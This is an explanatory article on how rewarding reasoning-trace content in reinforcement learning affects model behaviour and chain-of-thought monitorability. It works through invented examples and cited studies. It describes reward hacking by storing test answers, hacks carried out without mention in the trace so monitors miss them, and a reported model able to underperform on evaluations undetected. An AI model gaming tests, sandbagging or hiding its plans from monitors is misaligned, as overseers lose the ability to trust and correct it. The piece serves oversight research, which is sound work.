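# When Rewarding the Contents of a Reasoning Trace Distorts Final Behaviour

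## Reasoning traces, rewards and monitors

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives an answer or takes an action. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores what the model produces and training makes high-scoring text more likely. In the simplest setup, the grader scores only the output, meaning the final answer or action. Developers may also want the grader to score the trace, for reasons that include readability and safety. But developers also read traces to predict what a model will do, and traces trained to score well may be less useful for that.

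Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list of dates, and a grader runs the function on ten tests. In one scheme, the model earns a point if every test passes. In another, it can earn a second point if another grader reads the trace and judges that the reasoning sounds like an honest attempt. The model can pass the tests with a correct function, or with one that recognises the ten test inputs and returns stored answers. Returning stored answers is reward hacking, because it earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. If the trace contains a plan to store the answers, the second grader withholds its point. The model can then recover the point by dropping the plan, or by carrying it out without mentioning it in the trace. In the latter case, trace and behaviour have decoupled. Which of these does training produce, and under what conditions?

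### How reinforcement learning changes a trace

During training, the model samples several responses to the same prompt, each made up of a trace and an output. A grader scores each response. An update to the model's weights then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the higher-scoring responses more likely and those in the lower-scoring ones less likely.

"Better" needs a baseline, and a widely used method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, takes it from the group itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method. In the simplified version that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends, the advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

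advantage of response i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

Here G is the number of responses in the group. Four invented responses to the date-sorting task show what this does under each scheme.

| Response | Trace | Code | Test point | Trace point | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, both points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plans a real function | Correct | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| B | Plans to store the answers | Stored answers | 1 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
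| C | Describes a real function | Stored answers | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| D | Plans a real function | Has a bug | 0 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

With the tests alone, the average is 0.75, and training reinforces both hacks as strongly as the honest solution. Adding the trace point makes B's advantage negative, as intended, but it also doubles the advantage of C, the hack with the innocent trace. Whether the model shifts towards A or C depends on factors this arithmetic omits, including how often the model samples each kind of response, how reliably the second grader detects that C is a hack, and whether the model can produce the stored answers without first writing down the plan.

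In the outcome-scored version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in a response, including those in the trace. Under the tests-only scheme, the sentence in B's trace that mentions the stored answers therefore gets +0.25, although no grader read it, and the sensible reasoning in D gets −0.75 because of a later bug. Any single update is crude in this way, but over many thousands of samples the accidental rewards and penalties tend to cancel, and training reinforces text that tends to come before a pass.

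The original GRPO formula also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and averages over the length of each response. Neither operation changes the sign of any advantage in the table, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that both bias the result. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Averaging over length makes the penalty per token smaller for longer wrong responses, so wrong responses and their traces tend to grow, even though the reward does not depend on the trace.

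### Output rewards and trace rewards

An output reward is a score computed from the output alone. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* uses a typical one, which is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A trace reward is a score, positive or negative, that depends on the wording of the trace. Training with either kind of reward changes the traces, even though an output reward is not computed from them.

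The development of DeepSeek-R1 shows why a developer might move from the first to the second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for accuracy and for putting its reasoning in the right format. The model reasoned well, but the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its traces were hard to read and mixed languages, chiefly English and Chinese. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company added a reward for language consistency when training DeepSeek-R1. This mild trace reward was meant to make the trace easier for people to follow.

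Other trace rewards depend more on what the trace says. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a separate model scores each step of a solution. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from that point on. A grader may instead penalise suspicious intentions, as in the date-sorting example. Rewards or penalties for length are a borderline case because they directly affect how much the model writes and only indirectly affect what it writes.

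### Faithfulness and monitorability

Two easily confused properties of a trace matter for oversight. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects the computation that produced the output. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor, whether a person or another model, can infer properties of the model's behaviour from the trace. Unlike faithfulness, monitorability also depends on who is reading the trace and what they are looking for.

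A trace can be very useful to a monitor even if it omits much of the computation. For example, the date-sorting model might write "only ten inputs, store them" without explaining how it chose its data structure or its variable names. A monitor could still detect the problem from that one remark. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes this view. METR treats the trace as a scratchpad for memory and planning, and asks whether it holds enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. Most safety analyses may not need complete faithfulness, which is a much stricter requirement.

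A monitor can also misjudge a trace that contains the relevant text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code. They found a direction in one model's internal activations associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the reasoning step in the trace corresponds to something the model uses. They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one case, the jury accepted the model's claim that embedded null characters would cause a buffer overflow. Two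 human reviews rejected the claim, since the overflow is impossible there because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

Training can also change faithfulness and monitorability by different amounts. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to reason in fewer tokens. They measured faithfulness by how much a trace improved another model's predictions of the trained model's answers to related questions, as a share of the largest possible improvement. With one method, which penalises departures from a requested length, Olmo3-7B's traces shrank by around 70% and its faithfulness score fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But on a test of whether a monitor could spot answers biased towards a user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version,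 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Much of the loss of faithfulness came from less consistent answers. On one set of diabetes cases, Olmo3-7B's traces kept presenting blood glucose as the main risk factor after training, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. No trace could have compensated for that inconsistency, so the measure partly records a change in behaviour rather than in the text. Monitorability also dropped once compression passed a certain point. When the researchers planted misleading cues in medical questions, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer, the heaviest compression cut Qwen3-4B's monitorability from 0.87 to 0.62.

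### Scoring a monitor

Those last figures use a score from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which several later studies have adopted. In its plain form, which *OwlSight* (2026) sets out, it is the product of two rates:

monitorability score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean runs that it doesn't flag. Researchers call the product of the two rates g-mean², because it is the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that flags 18 of 100 misbehaving runs and leaves 95 of 100 clean runs unflagged scores 0.18 × 0.95, or about 0.17. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, however rare misbehaving runs are.

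An informative monitor can score lower than a coin toss. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, more than the monitor in the example, even though that monitor flags hacks 3.6 times as often as clean runs and a coin flags both equally often. The example monitor's score is low mostly because its threshold for raising the alarm is cautious. A change in the score after training may therefore come from the traces or from a threshold that no longer suits them, so it helps to see the two rates separately.

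Multiplying the rates stops a monitor from scoring higher merely because it raises more alarms. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared nudges that experimenters stated openly in prompts with nudges they only implied. In one setting, the monitor's detection rate was 11 points higher for the open nudges, but false alarms also rose, so the score barely changed, from 0.486 to 0.496.

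Experiments with nudges or hints need an adjusted score, because some answers that agree with a hint would have been the same without it. Suppose 80 of 100 runs give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and 20 of 100 give it when the hint is absent. The hint then accounts for about 60 of the 80. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80, the adjusted true positive rate is 48/60, or 80%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that this rate is only an upper bound. In this example, 20 of the 48 flags might have landed on runs that the hint did not affect, leaving 28 of 60, or 47%. The same unadjusted data fit both figures, so modest gains in the adjusted score deserve some caution.

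### Why developers value traces, and why they may lose them

The usual case for reading traces comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They argue that when training rewards only the output, the trace resembles the model's internal activations in that training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. The trace can therefore contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, for example, monitors that read the trace scored much higher for every model tested than monitors that saw only the response meant for the user.

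Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why an incriminating thought might appear in the trace. The first, necessity, is that some reasoning has to be written down. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each token. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only through a token the model writes, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must run through the text. The text is readable by default because models learn from human writing, although nothing in the architecture guarantees this. The second reason, propensity, is that models tend to think out loud even when they do not need to. Traces from reward-hacking models have contained phrases such as "Let's hack".

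Need is a more reliable reason than habit, because a model that needs the trace to carry out a plan cannot leave the plan out, whereas a habit can disappear under training. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much each has contributed to monitoring's success so far. The habit is inconsistent. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that models trained where hacks were available learned to use them and in most cases almost never mentioned it. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak replies that researchers overstate the problem by studying tasks too easy to require a trace, where a model's reasoning can be merely performative. That reply supports monitoring for difficult misbehaviour, but less so for the date-sorting hack, which needs hardly any reasoning.

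The position paper calls the opportunity fragile and lists several ways to lose it. Scaling up output-rewarded training could let traces drift away from legible English. New architectures could carry out long reasoning internally, without text. Developers could train the trace directly, to make it shorter, better reasoned or less offensive, and so weaken its link to the model's decisions. In some experiments, models penalised for bad reasoning kept hacking while producing benign traces. Training the output to look good may also alter the trace indirectly, because the same weights usually produce both. And if developers use traces to find and fix exploitable training environments, over successive training runs they may select for models whose traces reveal less.

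By late 2026, developers were reporting that some new models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its own trace than the preceding GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though its traces remained legible. The paper also mentions press reports that Astra's architecture allows more reasoning without a trace, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. A fall in monitorability is therefore not by itself evidence that somebody rewarded the trace.

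Korbak and colleagues do not want a flat ban on trace rewards either. They find it plausible, "though far from clear", that some supervision of the reasoning process could substantially improve how models behave. If the improvement were dramatic and monitorability fell only slightly, they think a developer might reasonably accept the loss.

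## What multi-task learning says about adding a second reward

Training a model on a trace reward as well as an output reward can make it harder to monitor, so we need to know whether the added reward improves the model's behaviour enough to justify that. Researchers studied the general problem of combining objectives long before reasoning models, in work on multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. A task added only in the hope that it helps the main one is called an auxiliary objective.

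### The effect of one training step

Let J_out be the average output reward that a model earns and J_trace its average trace reward. A developer who adds the trace reward trains on the sum

J = J_out + λ J_trace

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a point of trace reward counts relative to a point of output reward. In the date-sorting example, λ was 1.

Both averages depend on the model's weights, written θ. The gradient g_out is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which J_out rises as that weight rises. The gradient g_trace does the same for J_trace. A training step of size η (eta) moves the weights along the combined gradient:

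Δθ = η (g_out + λ g_trace)

For a small enough step, the change in output reward is the dot product of g_out with that movement:

ΔJ_out ≈ g_out · Δθ = η (‖g_out‖² + λ g_out · g_trace)

The term ‖g_out‖², the squared length of g_out, is the gain from training on the output alone and is never negative. The trace reward adds the other term, λ g_out · g_trace, which is positive when the gradients point broadly the same way and zero when they are at right angles. When they point broadly opposite ways, the term is negative, which is called interference.

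Suppose a model has two weights, with g_out = (1, 0) and g_trace = (−0.6, 0.8). Both gradients have length 1, and their dot product is −0.6. With the output reward alone, a step raises the output reward by 1 (in units of η). At λ = 1, the gain shrinks to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At λ = 2, it becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the step lowers the output reward even though that reward is still part of the objective. The gain reaches zero at λ = 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and is negative for any larger λ.

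By the same arithmetic, the trace reward changes by λ − 0.6. This is negative at λ = 0, so in this example training on the output alone makes the trace worse by the trace grader's standard, which is a case of spillover.

The analysis so far covers one small step, but the gradients change as the model learns. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, give an example with a single weight θ. The main loss, a quantity that training tries to lower, is (θ − 10)², and the auxiliary loss is θ². If training starts at θ = −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so adding the auxiliary loss speeds up progress on the main one. Once θ passes 0, the two conflict. With equal weighting, training settles at θ = 5, halfway between the two optima, where the main loss is still 25. A developer who saw only the early part of training would conclude that the auxiliary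 loss helps.

The one-step formula also omits the main reason for using auxiliary objectives. If the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, adding the second only makes the step larger. Du and colleagues argue that most of the benefit comes when the gradients are imperfectly aligned, because the auxiliary task then teaches the network features that the main task can use later.

This kind of interference occurs in language models. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. It derived a similar formula, in which an update on one response changes the log-probability of another by the product of the step size, the advantage and the dot product of their gradients. During training, the models' accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the share of problems they solved at least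 once in 256 attempts fell below the untrained model's after about 300 steps. Correct solutions to other problems also became less likely. The problems conflicted under a single output reward, so the result shows that interference can be large in language models, but not that trace rewards cause it.

### Remedies for conflicting gradients

As a safeguard, Du and colleagues propose using the auxiliary gradient at each step only if the cosine of the angle between it and the main gradient is not negative. The cosine is the dot product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. They prove that the main loss still converges if the steps are small enough, though possibly more slowly than it would alone.

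The researchers tested the cosine rule on agents that moved around a 15-by-15 grid. A teacher agent learned grids with rewards worth 5 and 10 points. The researchers then removed the 10-point rewards and trained new agents, with imitating the teacher as an auxiliary objective. The teacher's behaviour was useful for getting around but wrong about the final destination. Across 1,000 pairs of grids, agents that learned from reward alone scored slightly above 1 point after 10,000 steps. Agents that also imitated the teacher throughout learned quickly but then stayed at 1 point. Agents that used the cosine rule averaged 3 points.

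But the cosine rule depends on noisy estimates. With a perfect teacher, it did worse than constant imitation because noise made it reject useful guidance. In an image-classification test with an unhelpful auxiliary task, the rule didn't block the harm until around step 15,000. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) later turned a gradient cosine into a trace reward, which is higher for a correct response if its gradient resembles that of an expert solution.

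A less drastic remedy keeps part of the conflicting gradient. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When two gradients have a negative cosine, PCGrad removes from each the component that opposes the other:

g_i becomes g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j

Here is what each method does with the two-weight example. Changes are in units of η.

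| Method | Direction of the step | Change in output reward | Change in trace reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reward alone | (1, 0) | +1.00 | −0.60 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | (0.4, 0.8) | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | (−0.2, 1.6) | −0.20 | +1.40 |
| Cosine rule, any λ | (1, 0) | +1.00 | −0.60 |
| PCGrad, λ = 1 | (0.64, 1.28) | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| PCGrad, λ = 2 | (0.64, 2.08) | +0.64 | +1.28 |

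At λ = 1, PCGrad's step is exactly 1.6 times the weighted sum's step, so using the weighted sum with a larger step size would have given the same apparent improvement. At λ = 2, PCGrad in effect lowers the weight to about 1.18, because its step matches that of a weighted sum with that λ and a larger step size.

Yu and colleagues expect conflict between gradients to do damage when it coincides with a large difference in their sizes and with high curvature, which makes a step look more helpful than it turns out to be, but not on its own. On Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned every task in a set of 10 and about 70% of the tasks in a set of 50. A single network trained normally learned fewer than half of the tasks in each set.

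Later work attributes much of this advantage to weak baselines. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) proved that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the task weights from step to step, as in the table. They also reran the Meta-World comparison after stabilising the ordinary method with standard techniques, such as a larger store of past experience and better reward scaling. No specialised method significantly beat a plain sum of the task losses. On a 40-task set of face images, PCGrad took roughly 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data.

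Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with translation models in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate from English into French and Chinese and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Increasing that share made Chinese translation worse, tracing out a trade-off curve. PCGrad and the other specialised methods gave results on the same curve, which a fixed weighting could also achieve. A larger model improved both languages at every weighting. When they replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had far less data, a single weighting gave the best results for both languages on new text, even though improving one language still worsened the other on the training data.

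None of these experiments used trace rewards, but they suggest that a trace reward that hurts the output at one value of λ may be harmless at another, so a fair test needs several values. They also suggest that a conflict between gradients during training is not enough to predict how the finished model will perform.

One reason not to carry these remedies over directly is that they all protect the output reward, which is faulty in the date-sorting example because stored answers pass the tests. If the model is learning to store answers, g_out points partly towards more hacking. The gradient from a trace penalty that discouraged hacking would then have a negative dot product with g_out, and the cosine rule would switch the penalty off just when it was needed. If the test score falls after a developer adds a trace penalty, the model could have become worse at sorting dates, or it could have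 stopped storing answers. Only a check that played no part in training, such as fresh test inputs, can distinguish the two.

### Several rewards in GRPO

λ gives less control than the equation suggests, partly because of how GRPO rescales rewards. Standard GRPO adds up a response's rewards, then rescales the total using the group's average and standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase the difference between earning one reward and earning both. In a group of two responses with two pass-or-fail rewards, if one response earns nothing and the other earns one point, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the other response earns both points. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that standard GRPO cannot distinguish responses with the same total, however they earned it.

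*Decomposer* (2026), which covers converting music into programs, notes that summing the rewards first also lets the one that varies most dominate the others, whatever the intended weights. If a grader marks traces from 0 to 10 while the tests give 0 or 1, a failing program with a trace mark of 8 scores higher than a working one with a trace mark of 5.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them. In their example, the response that earns both points now gets +1.41 instead of +0.71. But separate normalisation magnifies small differences when a trace grader's scores are nearly equal. Suppose four traces score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. After normalisation, the last gets +1.5 and the others −0.5 each, the same values the tests would give if one program passed and three failed. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise in the grader, then counts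 as much as solving the task. Liu and colleagues' length and format rewards were all-or-nothing, so their experiments hardly test this case.

Their experiments do show how a model can learn an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. They trained models on competition mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score reached its maximum within roughly 100 steps, while correctness fell and later recovered. In a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many responses exceeded the limit. The number clearly increased only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

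Before this training, the larger model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, was 55.4%. It fell to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO. When the researchers gave the length point only for correct answers, GDPO reached 57.7%. On some easier benchmarks, accuracy held steady or rose even with the ordinary length reward. These comparisons are with the original model rather than one trained on correctness alone, so they do not isolate how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

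A reward for innocent-sounding reasoning could behave like the length reward. Leaving out a sentence about stored answers is probably much easier to learn than writing a correct function, so the model may learn to change its wording first, even with a modest λ.

### Paying for progress

Reinforcement-learning researchers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a goal that it would rarely reach by chance. This practice, called reward shaping, can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and ended up riding in circles to collect its shaping reward.

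The slides present a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who found a form of shaping that avoids such failures. The developer chooses a potential Φ (phi), which assigns a score to every state, and pays the agent for the change in that score:

extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ (gamma) is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. For a reasoning model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and Φ might be a grader's score for the partial solution, such as the score from a process reward model.

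Suppose the grader marks three steps of a solution 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the developer uses the marks themselves as rewards, the total is 2.1, and the model can raise it to 3.0 by adding a fourth step that restates the third and receives another 0.9. If the developer instead rewards only the change in mark from one step to the next, with a starting mark of 0 and no discounting, the three steps receive 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, for a total of 0.9. The fourth step then adds no reward because it leaves the mark unchanged.

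That fixes the padding problem, but the trace is still rewarded for its final score. A trace that finishes at 0.9 gets more reward than one that finishes at 0.5, whatever the answer, so the model can still gain by polishing the last step. To remove this incentive, the potential has to take the same value, conventionally zero, whenever a response is finished. Ending the response with the 0.9 trace then adds 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, which brings its total to zero. With this terminal condition and no discounting, the total is always −Φ(start), which is the same for every response to a given prompt.

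The shaping therefore cannot change which responses are best. It has no effect in the version of GRPO that gives a whole response a single advantage, because every response receives the same bonus and subtracting the group average cancels it. It can matter only when training assigns credit to individual steps, where it may speed up learning by indicating which step improved the solution.

Ng and colleagues also show that the potential-based form is necessary to guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy in general. Any other shaping reward that depends on the agent's moves changes the best policy in at least one environment. This is a problem for using trace rewards for safety. If a correct function and a set of stored answers both pass every test, both are optimal under the output reward, and potential-based shaping leaves them tied. A trace reward can break the tie only if it can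 change what is optimal, and such a reward can also change it for the worse.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists have studied a similar problem in the design of pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure some of them only poorly. The worker finds effort burdensome and chooses how much to put into each task, and the wage rises with the measured results. Pay therefore affects both how hard the worker tries and how the worker divides effort between tasks.

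One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. Paying factory workers per item can likewise raise output but lower quality, or lead workers to neglect the machines they share. When workers must divide their attention between tasks, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the others become harder to measure. A fixed wage is sometimes best, even when one task can be measured well.

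The result depends on how the tasks interact in the worker's costs. Suppose a worker puts effort a into a measured task and effort b into an unmeasured one. The worker earns p for each unit of a and, out of professional pride, values each unit of b at 1. The personal cost is

cost = ½a² + ½b² + c·a·b

If c is positive, the tasks are substitutes, because effort on one makes effort on the other harder. If c is negative, they are complements. The worker's best choice of unmeasured effort is b = (1 − cp)/(1 − c²), so raising p, the pay for the measured task, reduces unmeasured effort when the tasks are substitutes and increases it when they are complements. For example, doubling p from 1 to 2 cuts b from 0.67 to 0 when c = 0.5, but raises it from 2 to 2.67 when c = −0.5.

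For a trace reward, the measured task is writing text that the grader scores highly. The developer cannot easily measure whether that text matches what the model goes on to do. If a model has to write out a plan to carry it out, clean text and clean behaviour are complements, since the model cannot easily produce one without the other. If the model can carry out a hack without writing anything down, they are closer to substitutes, and a stronger trace reward may only improve the wording. Korbak and colleagues' distinction between necessity and propensity therefore matters for training as well as for monitoring.

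The analogy is limited because a language model does not get tired and has no obvious counterpart to the worker's stock of attention. The closest counterparts are the limited length of a response and the capacity of the shared weights. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, which is hard to do here. It would mean using different weights for the trace and the output, but the same weights usually generate both.

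### Why a trace is not an ordinary second task

In the translation experiments, French and Chinese affected each other only through the weights they shared. A trace and an output have a further connection, because the model reads its own trace when it writes the output. The probability of a response splits into two factors:

P(trace and output, given the prompt) = P(trace, given the prompt) × P(output, given the prompt and the trace)

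A trace reward acts directly only on the first factor. It can still change the output, either by changing which traces the model writes or by altering shared weights that determine what the model does after a given trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes both effects in reverse, with output rewards changing the traces. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to producing safe-looking traces. Safe-looking traces can also make safe-looking outputs more likely, in which case training on outputs reinforces those traces.

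Invented numbers for the date-sorting model show how much depends on the second factor. Suppose half of its traces initially contain a plan to store the answers. The model hacks 90% of the time after writing the plan and 10% of the time otherwise. A trace penalty then cuts the share of traces with the plan to 10%.

| Per 100 responses | Traces with the plan | Hack rate without the plan | Total hacks | Hacks with the plan in the trace | Hacks without it |
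|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 50 | 10% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| After, if behaviour follows the trace | 10 | 10% | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| After, if behaviour stays the same | 10 | 46% | 50 | 9 | 41 |

In the middle row, the trace reward helps. The model writes the plan less often and hacks less often as a result. In the bottom row, the model also writes the plan less often, but it hacks as much as before, mostly without mentioning it in the trace. The trace grader records the same improvement in both rows, because the number of traces containing the plan falls from 50 to 10 in each.

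Even in the good outcome, the penalty makes oversight harder. Hacks fall from 50 to 18, but those that a monitor could not detect by looking for the plan rise from 5 to 9, because the model now writes more traces of the kind that gave no warning. Whether the developer is better off depends on how many of the original 45 visible hacks a monitor would have blocked. If it would have blocked them all, the penalty has made things slightly worse.

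The remaining possibility is interference, in which the trace reward makes the output worse. For instance, if the grader gives higher scores to confident, tidy reasoning, the model might stop writing out the checks that catch badly formatted dates. Its traces would then score better, but its functions would fail more often. The trace reward could also damage the output through the shared weights alone, as in the two-weight example.

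A trace reward can therefore help, interfere or decouple. This is an inference from the mathematics of shared weights and the way models generate text, and it still needs to be tested. The theory does not predict which effect will dominate in a given model, and one reward may have different effects on different tasks. A convincing experiment needs a comparison model trained on the output reward alone, so that researchers can attribute a change to the trace reward. It also needs a measure of behaviour that neither reward uses, because without one they may mistake decoupling for help, or the end of a hack for interference.

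### The cost of DeepSeek-R1's language reward

DeepSeek's reward for language consistency is a simple example from a widely used model. The company computed it as the share of words in the trace that were in the target language and added it directly to the accuracy reward, so λ was 1 in the notation above. The reward depends only on the language of the reasoning, not its content, so a model can hardly earn it without writing in the target language.

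The DeepSeek-R1 paper nevertheless reports a slight loss of performance. When a smaller model with 7 billion parameters was trained without the reward, its traces mixed languages more and more, but their language stayed consistent when it was trained with the reward. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. The increase in language mixing without the reward resembles the top row of the gradient table, where training on the output alone lowers the trace reward.

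By the definitions above, this is mild interference, though the comparison doesn't show why it happened. Switching languages may have helped the model reason, in which case the language reward removed something the output relied on. Or the two rewards may have competed for the same weights. DeepSeek kept the language reward for readability, despite the drop in performance.

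## Grading the steps of mathematical solutions

DeepSeek's language reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Rewards on content have a longer history in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of working. Process supervision means grading each line, and a process reward model (PRM) learns to do this. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict from a solution whether its final answer is right.

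Developers use both kinds of model in two ways. They can have a solver (the model that writes the solutions) produce many attempts and keep the highest-scoring one, which leaves the solver's weights unchanged, or they can train the solver on the scores. Only training pushes the solver to write traces that score well. Suppose one in a million of the solver's responses wrongly gets full marks from a PRM. A batch of 1,000 solutions would contain such a response about 0.1% of the time. Training can move the solver towards such responses gradually, because each update makes high-scoring text more common, including text that the PRM overrates.

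### Early results on grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested both uses on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters to solve the problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains a mistake. For example, one solution to a problem about face masks contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12.

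To make training data for the PRM, annotators compared the solver's attempts with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from the mistake onward counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

A PRM reads the problem and the solution so far, then outputs a number r_i between 0 and 1 for step i. Training usually adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*:

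loss = −Σ [y_i log r_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − r_i)]

Here y_i is 1 for a step labelled correct and 0 for a step labelled incorrect. If the PRM gives an incorrect step a score of 0.9, that step adds 2.30 to the loss, compared with only 0.11 for a score of 0.1.

Uesato and colleagues first used their reward models to select among 96 attempts at each problem, written by the solver they had fine-tuned on the dataset's worked solutions.

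| How they chose among the 96 attempts | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Selecting solutions with either model greatly reduced both kinds of error. The ORM did nearly as well as the PRM, although its training labels recorded only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with labels based on the final answer (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

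The researchers then trained the solver. In the PRM version, the solver proposed 96 candidates for each next step, and a program kept the one with the highest PRM score, until the solution reached an answer or 15 steps. The solver then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. The researchers repeated this for five rounds and kept the round with the lowest final-answer error.

| Training after fine-tuning | Final-answer error, single attempt | Final-answer error, reward model chooses from 96 |
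|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% |
| Imitate attempts with correct answers | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| Imitate attempts the ORM prefers | 31.2% | 12.7% |
| Imitate steps the PRM prefers | 34.4% | 12.9% |

The single-attempt column isolates what the solver itself learned. Training with the PRM reduced its error by 6.7 percentage points, about as much as training on correct answers. Training with the ORM reduced it more than either. When a reward model chose from 96 attempts, the training made much less difference.

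The effect on the traces is harder to determine. When the PRM chose the solution, trace error was 3.8% with PRM training and 3.5% without it, so nearly all the improvement from 11.4% came from selection. A clearer comparison started from a solver that had seen only five worked examples in its prompt. When the ORM chose the solution, trace error was 12.4% after training on correct answers and 5.5% after training on the ORM's scores. This suggests that a reward sensitive to the reasoning can improve the reasoning. The evidence is weak, though, because the 12.4% figure ranges from 2.1% if both raters must report a mistake to 22.8% if one is enough.

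### A larger test of selection

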